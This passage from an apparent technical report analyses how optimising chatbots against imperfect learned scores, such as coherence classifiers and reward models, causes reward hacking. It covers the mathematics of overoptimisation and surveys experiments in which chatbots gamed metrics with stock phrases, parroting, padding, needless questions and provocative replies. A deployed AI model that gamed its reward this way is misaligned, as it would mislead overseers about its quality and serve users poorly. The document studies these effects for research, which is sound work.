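LLM judges don't replace human readers either. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) found that GPT-4 classed only about 70% of replies as coherent, while human raters accepted at least 88%. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the best judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human judgments at only 0.34 for the intention of replies and 0.35 for their style. Its correlations were above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, though the test used only 50 samples.

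### What automatic scores are good for

Despite these problems, automatic scores often correctly show whether a change helps or hurts. In Nie's experiment, people confirmed that reranking helped, and Welleck and colleagues' live conversations also suggested that it did. In *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents* (2020), three people labelled the top five of 20 retrieved replies before and after reranking, and found the reranked replies more consistent with the speaker's profile.

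A classifier that shares training data with the system it evaluates can also accurately measure the size of an improvement. Arora and colleagues' main proposal is a chatbot whose built-in classifier steers it away from unwanted words as it writes. On toxic prompts, their automatic evaluator rated 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies and 90.3% of the new one's as safe. People rated 36% (54 of 150) and 71% (107 of 150) as safe. The evaluator overestimated the safety of both chatbots, but human ratings improved by at least as much. This result concerns safety, though, and contradictions may be harder to judge because they depend on the earlier conversation.

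Translation has a similar example. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found a worrying disagreement between trained metrics and overlap metrics after reranking, but human judges still tended to prefer translations from tuned reranking and similar methods. A gap between proxy and true scores is therefore no reason to assume that the improvement was imaginary.

Automatic evaluators can also help compare systems and find promising versions cheaply, even if their judgments of individual conversations are unreliable. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* agreed only moderately with people, but it ranked the two systems in the same order as people did in 84.3% of the 51 pairs where human ratings differed significantly. Such a judge could be less accurate on a system optimised against it.

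### What a sound test would include

A better test would compare the original and optimised chatbots on the same new contexts, at several strengths of optimisation. For reranking, that could mean choosing from 1, 5, 20 and 100 drafts. If the classifier's score keeps rising while human ratings level off or fall, the developer can stop optimising at the point where the ratings stop improving.

The test should include an automatic evaluator with different training data. For a classifier trained on DECODE, a detector trained on contradictions by chatbots would be a good choice. But the main evidence should come from people who don't know which chatbot wrote which reply. *Score Before You Speak* (2025), which trains chatbots on replies labelled with quality scores, shows that a human check can be fairly small. On 100 samples rated on a scale of 1 to 3, the average rose from 2.35 to 2.61 for relevance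 to the context and from 2.58 to 2.86 for consistency with the persona. Both increases were statistically significant.

Counting contradictions takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the contradiction rate from 31.8% to 25.6% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 830 replies from each version. With three judges per reply, that is nearly 5,000 judgements. This workload helps explain why researchers so often rely on a classifier.

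Raters should also read whole conversations. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a model that plays the user while the assistant's replies come from a recorded conversation. The model skips the first question in the recording and starts by asking for a simpler explanation for an eight-year-old, then moves on to thunder. The recorded replies no longer fit what the model says, so the conversation is incoherent. A judge that scored each of the model's turns in isolation still gave it a perfect 1.0, because each turn sounded human. It scored 0.0 in a blind comparison with the complete human conversation.

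Repetition needs its own measure. Cui and colleagues used *distinct-n*, the number of different n-word sequences in a conversation divided by the total number of such sequences. For example, "tell me more, tell me more" contains five two-word sequences, of which three are different, so its distinct-2 is 0.6. A chatbot that used the same stock reply once in every conversation would hardly lower this measure, so a developer should also calculate distinct-n across conversations.

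Informativeness is harder to count, but raters could judge whether each reply answers the user's question and whether it is specific to the conversation. In the tomato conversation, "That's interesting, tell me more" would fail both checks.

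## Why can optimising an imperfect score make replies worse?

When a classifier picks the best of several drafts, the winner's score is usually too high. Suppose the classifier's errors are random and average zero across all drafts. Overrated drafts are more likely to come first, so the average error among winners is positive. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. In the robot-control experiments of *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), choosing among more candidates also increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high.

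The winner's curse explains why the chosen reply is worse than its score suggests. The score must also have another kind of error for the reply to be worse than one chosen from fewer drafts.

### Random errors

Let X be the true quality of a reply and Z the classifier's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when the error is independent of quality and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If both average zero, then for a reply with proxy score s,

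expected quality = s × Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is ½, and each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. The table applies this to best-of-n, with both variances set to 1.

| Drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Its average quality | Average quality with a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
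| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and quality grows from 1.32 points with 20 drafts to 2.29 with 1,000, but quality keeps rising. Larger errors would shrink the fraction of the score gain that reflects real quality, but could not make it negative, so errors of this kind make optimisation less effective without making the replies worse. However, Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and concluded that their reward models must also make errors of another kind.

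### Errors that take over at the top

Quality falls when, among replies that already score very highly, those with even higher scores tend to be worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse how this can happen in tasks where every reply is either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right reply scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong one. This depends mostly on which group has the higher average score when there are few drafts, and on which has the more extreme high scores when there are many.

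For example, suppose half of a chatbot's drafts are coherent. Their scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The incoherent drafts' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the share of drafts that are coherent changes with the score as follows.

| Drafts scoring above | Share that are coherent (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66 |
| 2 | 63 |
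| 3 | 50 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 7 |

With a handful of drafts, the winner usually scores around 2 and is more likely than not to be coherent. With thousands, it scores above 4 and is probably incoherent. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* ≈ exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) replies. In this example n* is e², or about 7 drafts. If the incoherent drafts had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1.5, it would be about 270,000. So two classifiers that look much alike on ordinary replies could start to do harm at very different points.

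The pattern also occurs in practice. Yano and colleagues tested several leading reward models, which learn to score replies from preferences between them. The reward models scored 10,000 replies for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a language model. Correct replies had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong replies often varied more. On some problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts increased.

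Gao and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because a reward model learns from ordinary replies, while strong optimisation finds unusual ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this *extremal Goodhart*, and they call the effect of random noise *regressional Goodhart*. Both names come from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

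A single rare fault in the classifier can make replies worse. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is an evasive reply such as "That's interesting, tell me more", and the classifier always ranks it first. The chance that best-of-n picks an evasive reply is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 20 drafts that is only 2%, so a test of that size would show little sign of the problem. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 drafts and is practically 100% with 60,000.

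### Measuring how far best-of-n goes

The number of drafts is a poor scale for the strength of optimisation, since going from 1 to 20 changes the replies far more than going from 1,001 to 1,020. Researchers usually use the KL divergence from the original chatbot instead. Rank all possible replies by their score, and let u be the share of the chatbot's replies that score no higher than a given one. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n independent drafts, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹). The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

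KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 2.05 nats for 20 drafts, 2.71 for 40 and 5.91 for 1,000. When the number of drafts is already large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats.

The formula assumes that no two replies get the same score and that the chatbot is unlikely to write the same reply twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula gives only an upper limit. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent samples, so it doesn't apply to the 20 beam-search candidates that Cui and colleagues reranked.

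### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Tracing how quality changes along this scale would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to compare pairs of replies and label the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model's score, using best-of-n or PPO, and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

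Quality first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Quality is set to zero for the original chatbot. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held.

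The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts | KL (nats) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats. Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 drafts, and the decline after the peak is slow. Quality would return to that of the original chatbot only at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. The result depends heavily on β. If β were 0.5, quality would peak at only 0.5 with about 6 drafts, and 20 drafts would be past the peak.

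Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot started with better replies than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the replies and to make them worse. A chatbot trained to a distance of 4 nats is therefore not comparable to one that picks from 147 drafts, even though that also works out to about 4 nats. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted quality against the proxy score instead of KL.

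The gold model is also imperfect, as one of the paper's examples shows. When the chatbot was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", its top-scoring answer among 10 drafts was a sponge. Among 100 drafts it was a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The curves measure how far the small model departs from the larger gold model, but not the gold model's own errors about people.

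### Later measurements

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). These methods train a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted this well. When the constraint on KL was loose, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data. However, the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline when trained with one of the three methods, so the fall isn't universal at the strengths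 people use.

The original work found no clear law for the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest quality. This peak quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The results were similar for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which the researchers reweighted existing replies by their scores instead of training a chatbot.

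Their theory also gives a rule for how far to optimise. The KL divergence at which quality peaks grows only with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons therefore add about 2.3 nats, enough to justify choosing among roughly ten times as many drafts. Quality improves even more slowly, because it grows with the square root of the divergence.

### What a KL penalty does

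A KL penalty like the one Cui and colleagues used may not prevent over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the chatbot had moved. At the same distance, a chatbot trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but was no better according to the gold model. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early, which can still be useful. The researchers used no explicit penalty in their other experiments, and they warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

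In their mathematical analysis, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also treat the proxy score as quality plus error, and ask how common extreme errors are. The error is *light-tailed* if errors become rarer at least exponentially fast as they get larger, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rarer more slowly than that.

The penalty works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the ideal policy's quality increases without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, however, a policy can reach an enormous proxy score while staying very close to the reference model and being no better than it. Suppose one reply in a million has a mistaken score of 1,000, while normal scores are near zero. Raising that reply's frequency to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward. The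 KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of replies stay as they were. At Cui's penalty weight of 0.2, the resulting penalty is less than 0.02.

If the score can't exceed 1, the same change adds at most 0.01 to the reward and incurs a penalty of 0.016, so it isn't worth making. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this catastrophic outcome. They also found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only modest scores, and the replies were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would incur a penalty of over 13 nats. But they think real errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case their guarantee doesn't apply. One example is an evasive reply that scores highly because it asserts nothing.

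### When quality turns

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once as best-of-n or a related method optimises more strongly. First, stronger optimisation must consistently shift probability towards higher-scoring replies. More precisely, if one reply scores higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's must increase at a positive rate at every n. Best-of-n meets this condition if the drafts are independent and no scores tie. Second, the measure of true quality must have upper and lower limits.

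Four outcomes are possible, depending on how true quality changes as the classifier's score rises, both near the bottom of its ranking and near the top.

| Quality near the bottom | Quality near the top | Effect of more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady gain |
| Rises | Falls | Rise, then fall |
| Falls | Rises | Fall, then rise |
| Falls | Falls | Steady decline |

Yano and colleagues arrived at the same four patterns for right and wrong answers.

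The theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded measure of quality. It holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking. As a counterexample to the broader claim, suppose quality is 1 for replies between the 13.5th and 60.7th percentiles of the ranking and between the 99.8th and 99.95th, and 0 for all others. The chance that the highest-ranked of n drafts falls between percentiles a and b, written as fractions, is bⁿ − aⁿ. Average quality therefore falls from 0.47 with one draft to 0.04 with 30, rises to 0.47 with 1,000, and falls to 0 with 60,000. Classifiers that rank replies this way may be rare, but a developer who sees quality fall can't be certain that it will keep falling.

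Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but a decline is only one of its possible outcomes, and it occurs only with enough drafts to reach the part of the ranking where quality falls. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further than the evidence supports in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describing the eventual decline as "a structural guarantee". With independent normal errors, quality never declines, and in the experiments of Yano and colleagues some combinations of problem and model improved steadily. An imperfect score guarantees some disappointment, but whether quality declines depends on where the errors are.

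### From reward models to coherence classifiers

All these measurements used reward models or similar general measures of quality, whose scores can take a wide range of values. A coherence classifier usually has only two labels, and most of its scores may be close to 0 or 1. This could make over-optimisation milder or more severe, depending on how the developer uses the score.

Take the simplest case, a classifier that only passes or fails a reply. The reranker sends a randomly chosen draft from those that pass, or from all of them if none does. If a share p of the chatbot's drafts pass, then

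average quality = (1 − p)ⁿ × Q_fail + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × Q_pass

where Q_fail and Q_pass are the average quality of failing and passing drafts. As n increases, quality moves steadily towards Q_pass and levels off there. It can't rise and then fall. If evasive replies pass so often that Q_pass is below Q_fail, quality declines from the start, but it still levels off.

The KL divergence also cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is the share of drafts that pass, however many drafts there are. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one scored 0 and the other 1. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the usual formula grows without limit as drafts are added. In Nie's experiment with top-k sampling, the detector passed 71% of the original drafts. If that share were the same in every context, the limit would be 0.34 nats, far below the 2.05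 that the formula gives for 20 drafts. In a difficult context where only one draft in 20 passed, the limit would be 3.0 nats.

Real classifiers rarely produce exact ties, though. A reranker that picks the highest score will choose a draft at 0.9999 over one at 0.9990, even if the difference means nothing. Best-of-n uses only the order of the drafts, so saturated scores don't protect against over-optimisation. If the order among near-perfect scores is random, quality levels off much as it does with ties. But if evasive or repetitive replies tend to rank highest among them, quality can rise while the reranker removes obvious contradictions, then fall as it chooses among the remaining drafts.

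Reinforcement learning does depend on the size of the difference between scores. With the probability as the reward and β = 0.2, going from 0.9990 to 0.9999 would raise a reply's odds in the ideal policy by less than 0.5%, so there is almost no pressure to improve scores further once most replies score near 1. With a logit as the reward, the same change in probability still changes the odds by a large factor, so the pressure continues. Logits also have no upper limit, so the protection that Kwa and colleagues describe for bounded rewards no longer applies automatically.

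The other difference is that a preference reward model at least aims to measure overall quality, whereas a contradiction detector does not and may rank evasive replies highest. Its errors would then be at the top of the ranking, where they do the most damage. A developer could see contradictions fall while the conversation got worse overall, much as Cai and colleagues' teaching chatbot became more coherent but worse overall on paper abstracts. They compared only one strength of optimisation with the original, so a weaker one might have improved both ratings.

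The effect of reranking can also add up over a conversation. Choosing the best of 20 independent drafts moves a single reply by at most 2.05 nats, but over ten turns the total can reach 20.5 nats. The curves of Gao and colleagues describe single replies, so they don't cover what happens when each chosen reply becomes part of the context for the next. An evasive answer on the second turn does little harm by itself, but it leaves the user's question open and gives the chatbot less to be coherent with on the third.

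## What do conversational models do when they game a learned score?

An evasive reply such as "That's interesting, tell me more" would satisfy even a contradiction detector that made no mistakes, and so would several other kinds of bad reply. Suppose the vegetarian with four tomatoes asks what to cook tonight, and the chatbot, which has mentioned that it has never baked, drafts these:

- "What kind of food do you like?"
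- "You're right, tomatoes are wonderful."
- "As I said, I've never baked anything."

A chatbot can avoid contradicting anything, without answering the user, by asking a question, agreeing with her or restating an earlier turn. A question usually makes no claims, agreement repeats a claim the user has made, and a restatement repeats one of the chatbot's own. If the contradiction detector compares a reply only with the chatbot's own remarks, it will also pass agreement with something false, unless the chatbot said otherwise earlier. Long replies should be riskier because every extra claim is another chance to contradict something, so I expect training against such a detector to favour short ones.

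This is an inference from how the detectors work. The experiments below used other learned scores, some much closer to a coherence classifier than others.

### A reward for agreeing with known facts

The closest reward comes from Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*. They trained a chatbot on Persona-Chat conversations, partly with the scores of an NLI model that had learned from Dialogue NLI. For a persona with |p| facts, this part of the reward was

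R₁ = (1/|p|) Σ [P(fact entails or is entailed by the reply) − 2 × P(contradiction)]

where the first term is the NLI model's probability for its "entailment" label. With five facts, a reply that restates one of them and is neutral towards the rest gets about 0.2. A question gets about 0, and a reply that contradicts one fact gets about −0.4. The question is still safer than a contradiction, but restating facts pays better than either, and a reply that managed to recite the whole persona would get close to 1.

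The researchers point out that a chatbot could maximise R₁ by repeating its persona and ignoring the topic, so they gave R₁ a weight of only 0.4 and added rewards for similarity to the previous utterance, for fluency and for not repeating words. With the combined reward, the share of reply–fact pairs that the NLI model labelled as entailment rose by 3.41 percentage points, while the share it labelled as contradictions fell by only 0.07 points. So the higher consistency score came almost entirely from the chatbot talking about its persona more often.

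That isn't necessarily gaming, because people in Persona-Chat are supposed to reveal their characters. Word overlap with the human replies rose slightly, from 17.06 to 17.78, but this is only weak evidence that the chatbot wasn't just reciting facts. The researchers had used the same overlap measure to choose the weights, and human replies in this dataset are full of persona facts too. Human evaluation did find more replies consistent with the persona.

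The example also shows that the choice of label affects how a model games the score. Rewarding the absence of contradiction encourages the model to say little, and rewarding entailment encourages it to repeat itself.

### Replies that fool learned metrics

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that a stock phrase can outscore a real reply. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta et al., 2019) tested ADEM, a neural network trained on human ratings to score replies from 1 to 5. ADEM compares a reply with the conversation and with a reference reply written by a person. The test used Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated 4 or higher on average.

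| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The conversation so far, repeated | 3.03 |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

The learned metric ADEM scored "fantastic! how are you?" higher than the real reply in 86.93% of conversations. The other stock phrase reported did slightly worse than real replies, so ADEM overrated certain phrases rather than vague replies in general. A chatbot in training could find those phrases by trial and error.

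The researchers also searched 470,000 replies from unrelated Twitter conversations for the one that ADEM scored highest in each context, which is much like reranking a very large number of drafts. ADEM gave these replies an average score of 3.93, well above the real replies, but people who rated 250 of them on the same scale gave an average of 1.9. For example, ADEM's top choice for a user getting over a cold was an offer of an autographed item.

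ADEM isn't a coherence classifier, and some of its problems were specific to its design. Nearly all its scores fell in a narrow band around 2.75, which Sai and colleagues traced to the way it multiplies vectors. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) introduced a later dataset, *DailyDialog++*, and used it to test models more like the classifiers in this report. The paper reported that trained metrics were very good at telling relevant replies from random ones. But when people wrote irrelevant replies designed to fool the metrics, the metrics classified most of these as relevant.

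### Training a chatbot to find the weakness

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, automated the search by training the chatbot Blenderbot with reinforcement learning, using one metric at a time as the entire reward. Each metric scores a reply given its context, as a coherence classifier does. The table shows four of them on Persona-Chat. The USR retrieval score comes from a model trained to distinguish real replies from random ones, and MAUDE was trained on similar examples. BlenderLM uses a language model's probabilities, and ATT is meant to distinguish human replies from machine-written ones.

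| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Original chatbot | Human replies | Fixed reply found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.61 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.977 |
| MAUDE | 0.36 | 0.844 | 0.951 | 0.933 |
| BlenderLM | 0.27 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.250 |
| ATT | −0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.813 |

For each metric, the last column gives the average score of a single reply used in every conversation. For MAUDE, the reply was a pair of questions about the user's work and free time. For USR retrieval, the reply began "I love to be a musician. I love music." USR retrieval scores matched human judgments better than those of any other metric in the table, but the fixed reply still scored higher than human replies.

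On two other datasets, the chatbot trained on USR retrieval became what Deriu and colleagues call a parrot. When one speaker described a sudden illness and the other asked about recent exercise, the chatbot repeated both turns almost word for word and scored 0.9986. Copying the current conversation works well against a classifier that has only learned to reject replies from other conversations. A third strategy was to fill a template with words from the context, for example "i'm not sure if i'd like to" followed by something the user had just said.

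These results are extreme, partly because the reward included no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and because the researchers ran each experiment ten times and kept the run with the highest reward. The collapse wasn't always complete. On Persona-Chat, the most common reply made up 80% of the output with USR retrieval and 70% with MAUDE, but only 14% with ATT and 1% with BlenderLM, where the researchers identified the strategy by reading the replies. People didn't rate the new replies, but the same two questions clearly can't suit every conversation.

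I think this is strong evidence of what unrestrained training can do with coherence classifiers trained on random replies. It is weaker evidence about contradiction detectors, which the researchers didn't test. A chatbot that copied its own earlier turns would probably score well on a contradiction detector, but one that copied the user's turns might not, because "I have three sons" can be true of the user and contradict what the chatbot has said about itself.

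ATT did poorly even though its designers had trained it against this kind of attack. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a chatbot to fool the classifier, added the successful replies to the classifier's training data as bad examples, and repeated the process with a fresh copy of the chatbot. In early rounds, mock-biblical gibberish was enough to fool the classifier. After about 30 rounds, its accuracy stayed above 75% even against new attacks. One pattern had fooled an earlier version in most contexts, so they added a second classifier that checks whether the reply belongs to the conversation.

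Deriu and colleagues' chatbot then gamed ATT with a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. But ATT was trained on Reddit and gave real human replies on Persona-Chat an average score of 0.0024, so it was barely working on that dataset before the attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well repeated attack and retraining works on conversations like those a metric was trained on.

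Attackers can game a learned score without reinforcement learning. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) used language models to write misleading replies, and every dialogue metric it tested was vulnerable, whatever its design.

### Keeping the user talking

The chatbots discussed so far all gamed a score in a laboratory dataset, but Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had sent to real users (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023). They trained RoBERTa classifiers to predict how the user would respond to a reply, such as whether they would answer at all, write at least 20 words, or write at least five words that sounded joyful. They then used each classifier to choose among 20 sampled drafts.

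Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the original chatbot. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the chosen reply minus the percentage in which they preferred the original.

| What the classifier predicts | Net preference | Asks for information (%) | Off-topic (%) | Controversial (%) | Unfriendly (%) |
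|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original chatbot) | – | 32.5 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| The user answers | −1.0 | 47.5 | 16.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing replies that the user was likely to answer raised the average classifier score from 0.957 to 0.999 but did not make the replies more popular. More of them were controversial or unfriendly, perhaps because a provoked user tends to write back. The classifier for long answers did not select more controversial replies, and people clearly preferred its choices overall, even though more of them were unfriendly.

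With only 200 replies per version, the rise in controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% is a little under two standard errors, if we treat the samples as independent, and the rise in unfriendly replies is only about one. The fall in controversial replies with the joy classifier, from 17.0% to 8.5%, is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors.

Questions became more common with every classifier. Part of that increase was not due to the classifiers, because picking the most probable of 20 sampled drafts already raised the share of information-seeking replies to 43%. The highest share with a classifier was well above that, at 60%, and some of these questions were off-topic.

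The method is the same as in coherence reranking, including the RoBERTa model and the 20 drafts, but the labels are very different. A contradiction detector doesn't predict what the user will do next, so I see no reason for it to favour provocation. It could well favour questions, but for a different reason, which is that they contain few claims. I expect those questions would be blander than the ones in this experiment.

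### Satisfying a language-model judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to predict what a person would say next in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday dialogues. For each context, the model wrote 16 replies, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more probable.

The reward came from a second copy of the same small model, which compared each reply with what the person in the dataset had said. It gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the same information. The model wrote out its reasoning before replying in one version of the experiment and replied directly in the other.

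The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The researchers then measured the probability each model gave to the real human replies. Two annotators also compared 100 replies from each model with the human originals, without knowing which was which. A model whose replies were as good as the human ones would win about half of these comparisons.

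| Training | Mean log-probability of human replies | Wins against human replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0 |
| Human replies | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Human replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

If these are averages per token, as is usual, the original model gave a typical word of the human reply a probability of about 2.8%, while the judge-trained model that reasoned first gave it about 0.004%. The human comparisons show that the replies got worse, since the model won more than a third of them before training and none afterwards. The fall in probability alone wouldn't prove this, because a model can write well in a style unlike the dataset's.

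The judge-trained models had found several ways to score well:

- They wrote extremely long replies.
- They needlessly reaffirmed details from the conversation.
- They asked clarifying questions that nobody needed.
- They put alternative replies in parentheses.
- They repeated recent turns word for word.

Some of these tricks make sense given what the judge rewarded. The model couldn't see the human reply, but a long answer, or several answers at once, was more likely to include whatever that reply contained. The researchers tried filtering out some simpler tricks and adding a reward based on length, but the model learned others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but that model was too expensive to use for training.

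The KL penalty also did very little to hold the model back. The paper gives its weight as 0.001 in one place and 0.01 in another. Even with the larger value and a reward between 0 and 2, the odds between two replies can shift by a factor of up to e²⁰⁰ under the formula for the ideal policy. Reasoning seems to have made the model better at pursuing a flawed reward.

Some of these tricks are more likely than others to work on a coherence classifier. A contradiction detector would probably not penalise reaffirmation, needless questions or verbatim repetition, and the model here learned all three. Length is less likely to help, because a contradiction detector doesn't reward information as this judge did, and a rambling reply has more chances to contradict itself. An LLM judge of coherence might behave like either this judge or a contradiction detector, depending on its instructions.

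### Training on human replies instead

The last two rows of the table use the real human replies as the target. Without reasoning, this is just the standard training that chatbots start with. Adding reasoning is harder, because the dataset doesn't record what people were thinking. The researchers therefore let the model write its own reasoning z and trained it to maximise

average over z of log p(human reply | context, z)

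Training makes the human reply more probable after the reasoning the model has written. It also makes a piece of reasoning more probable if it helped the model predict the human reply better than the other attempts did. This second part is reinforcement learning, with the log-probability of the human reply as the reward.

This reward is much harder to game than the judge's score, because the model is graded on a fixed sentence that someone else wrote, and padding its own answer wouldn't help. The judge scored text the model had written, so the model could fill it with whatever the judge scored highly.

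The model that reasoned before replying did slightly better with people, 49.75% against 47.25%, but the difference could easily be chance with only 100 conversations. An example in the paper is more suggestive. Someone says their cat has run away and they still hope she'll come back. The model with standard training asks whether they know where she went, which the researchers say the conversation had already answered. The reasoning model offers sympathy and mentions its own cat.

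However, the experiment doesn't show how well the model responds when it has written part of the context, because humans wrote all the training contexts and the annotators judged only the next turn.

### A counselling model that kept saying "Okay"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a far larger model, training a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to act as a counsellor. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 preferences between replies, derived from clinical psychologists' annotations, and picked the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs.

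The researchers checked the reward model's scores against MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. Over 200 steps of training, the reward model's score kept rising, while the MindEval score climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. If we accept MindEval as the measure of quality, this is over-optimisation as defined in the previous section.

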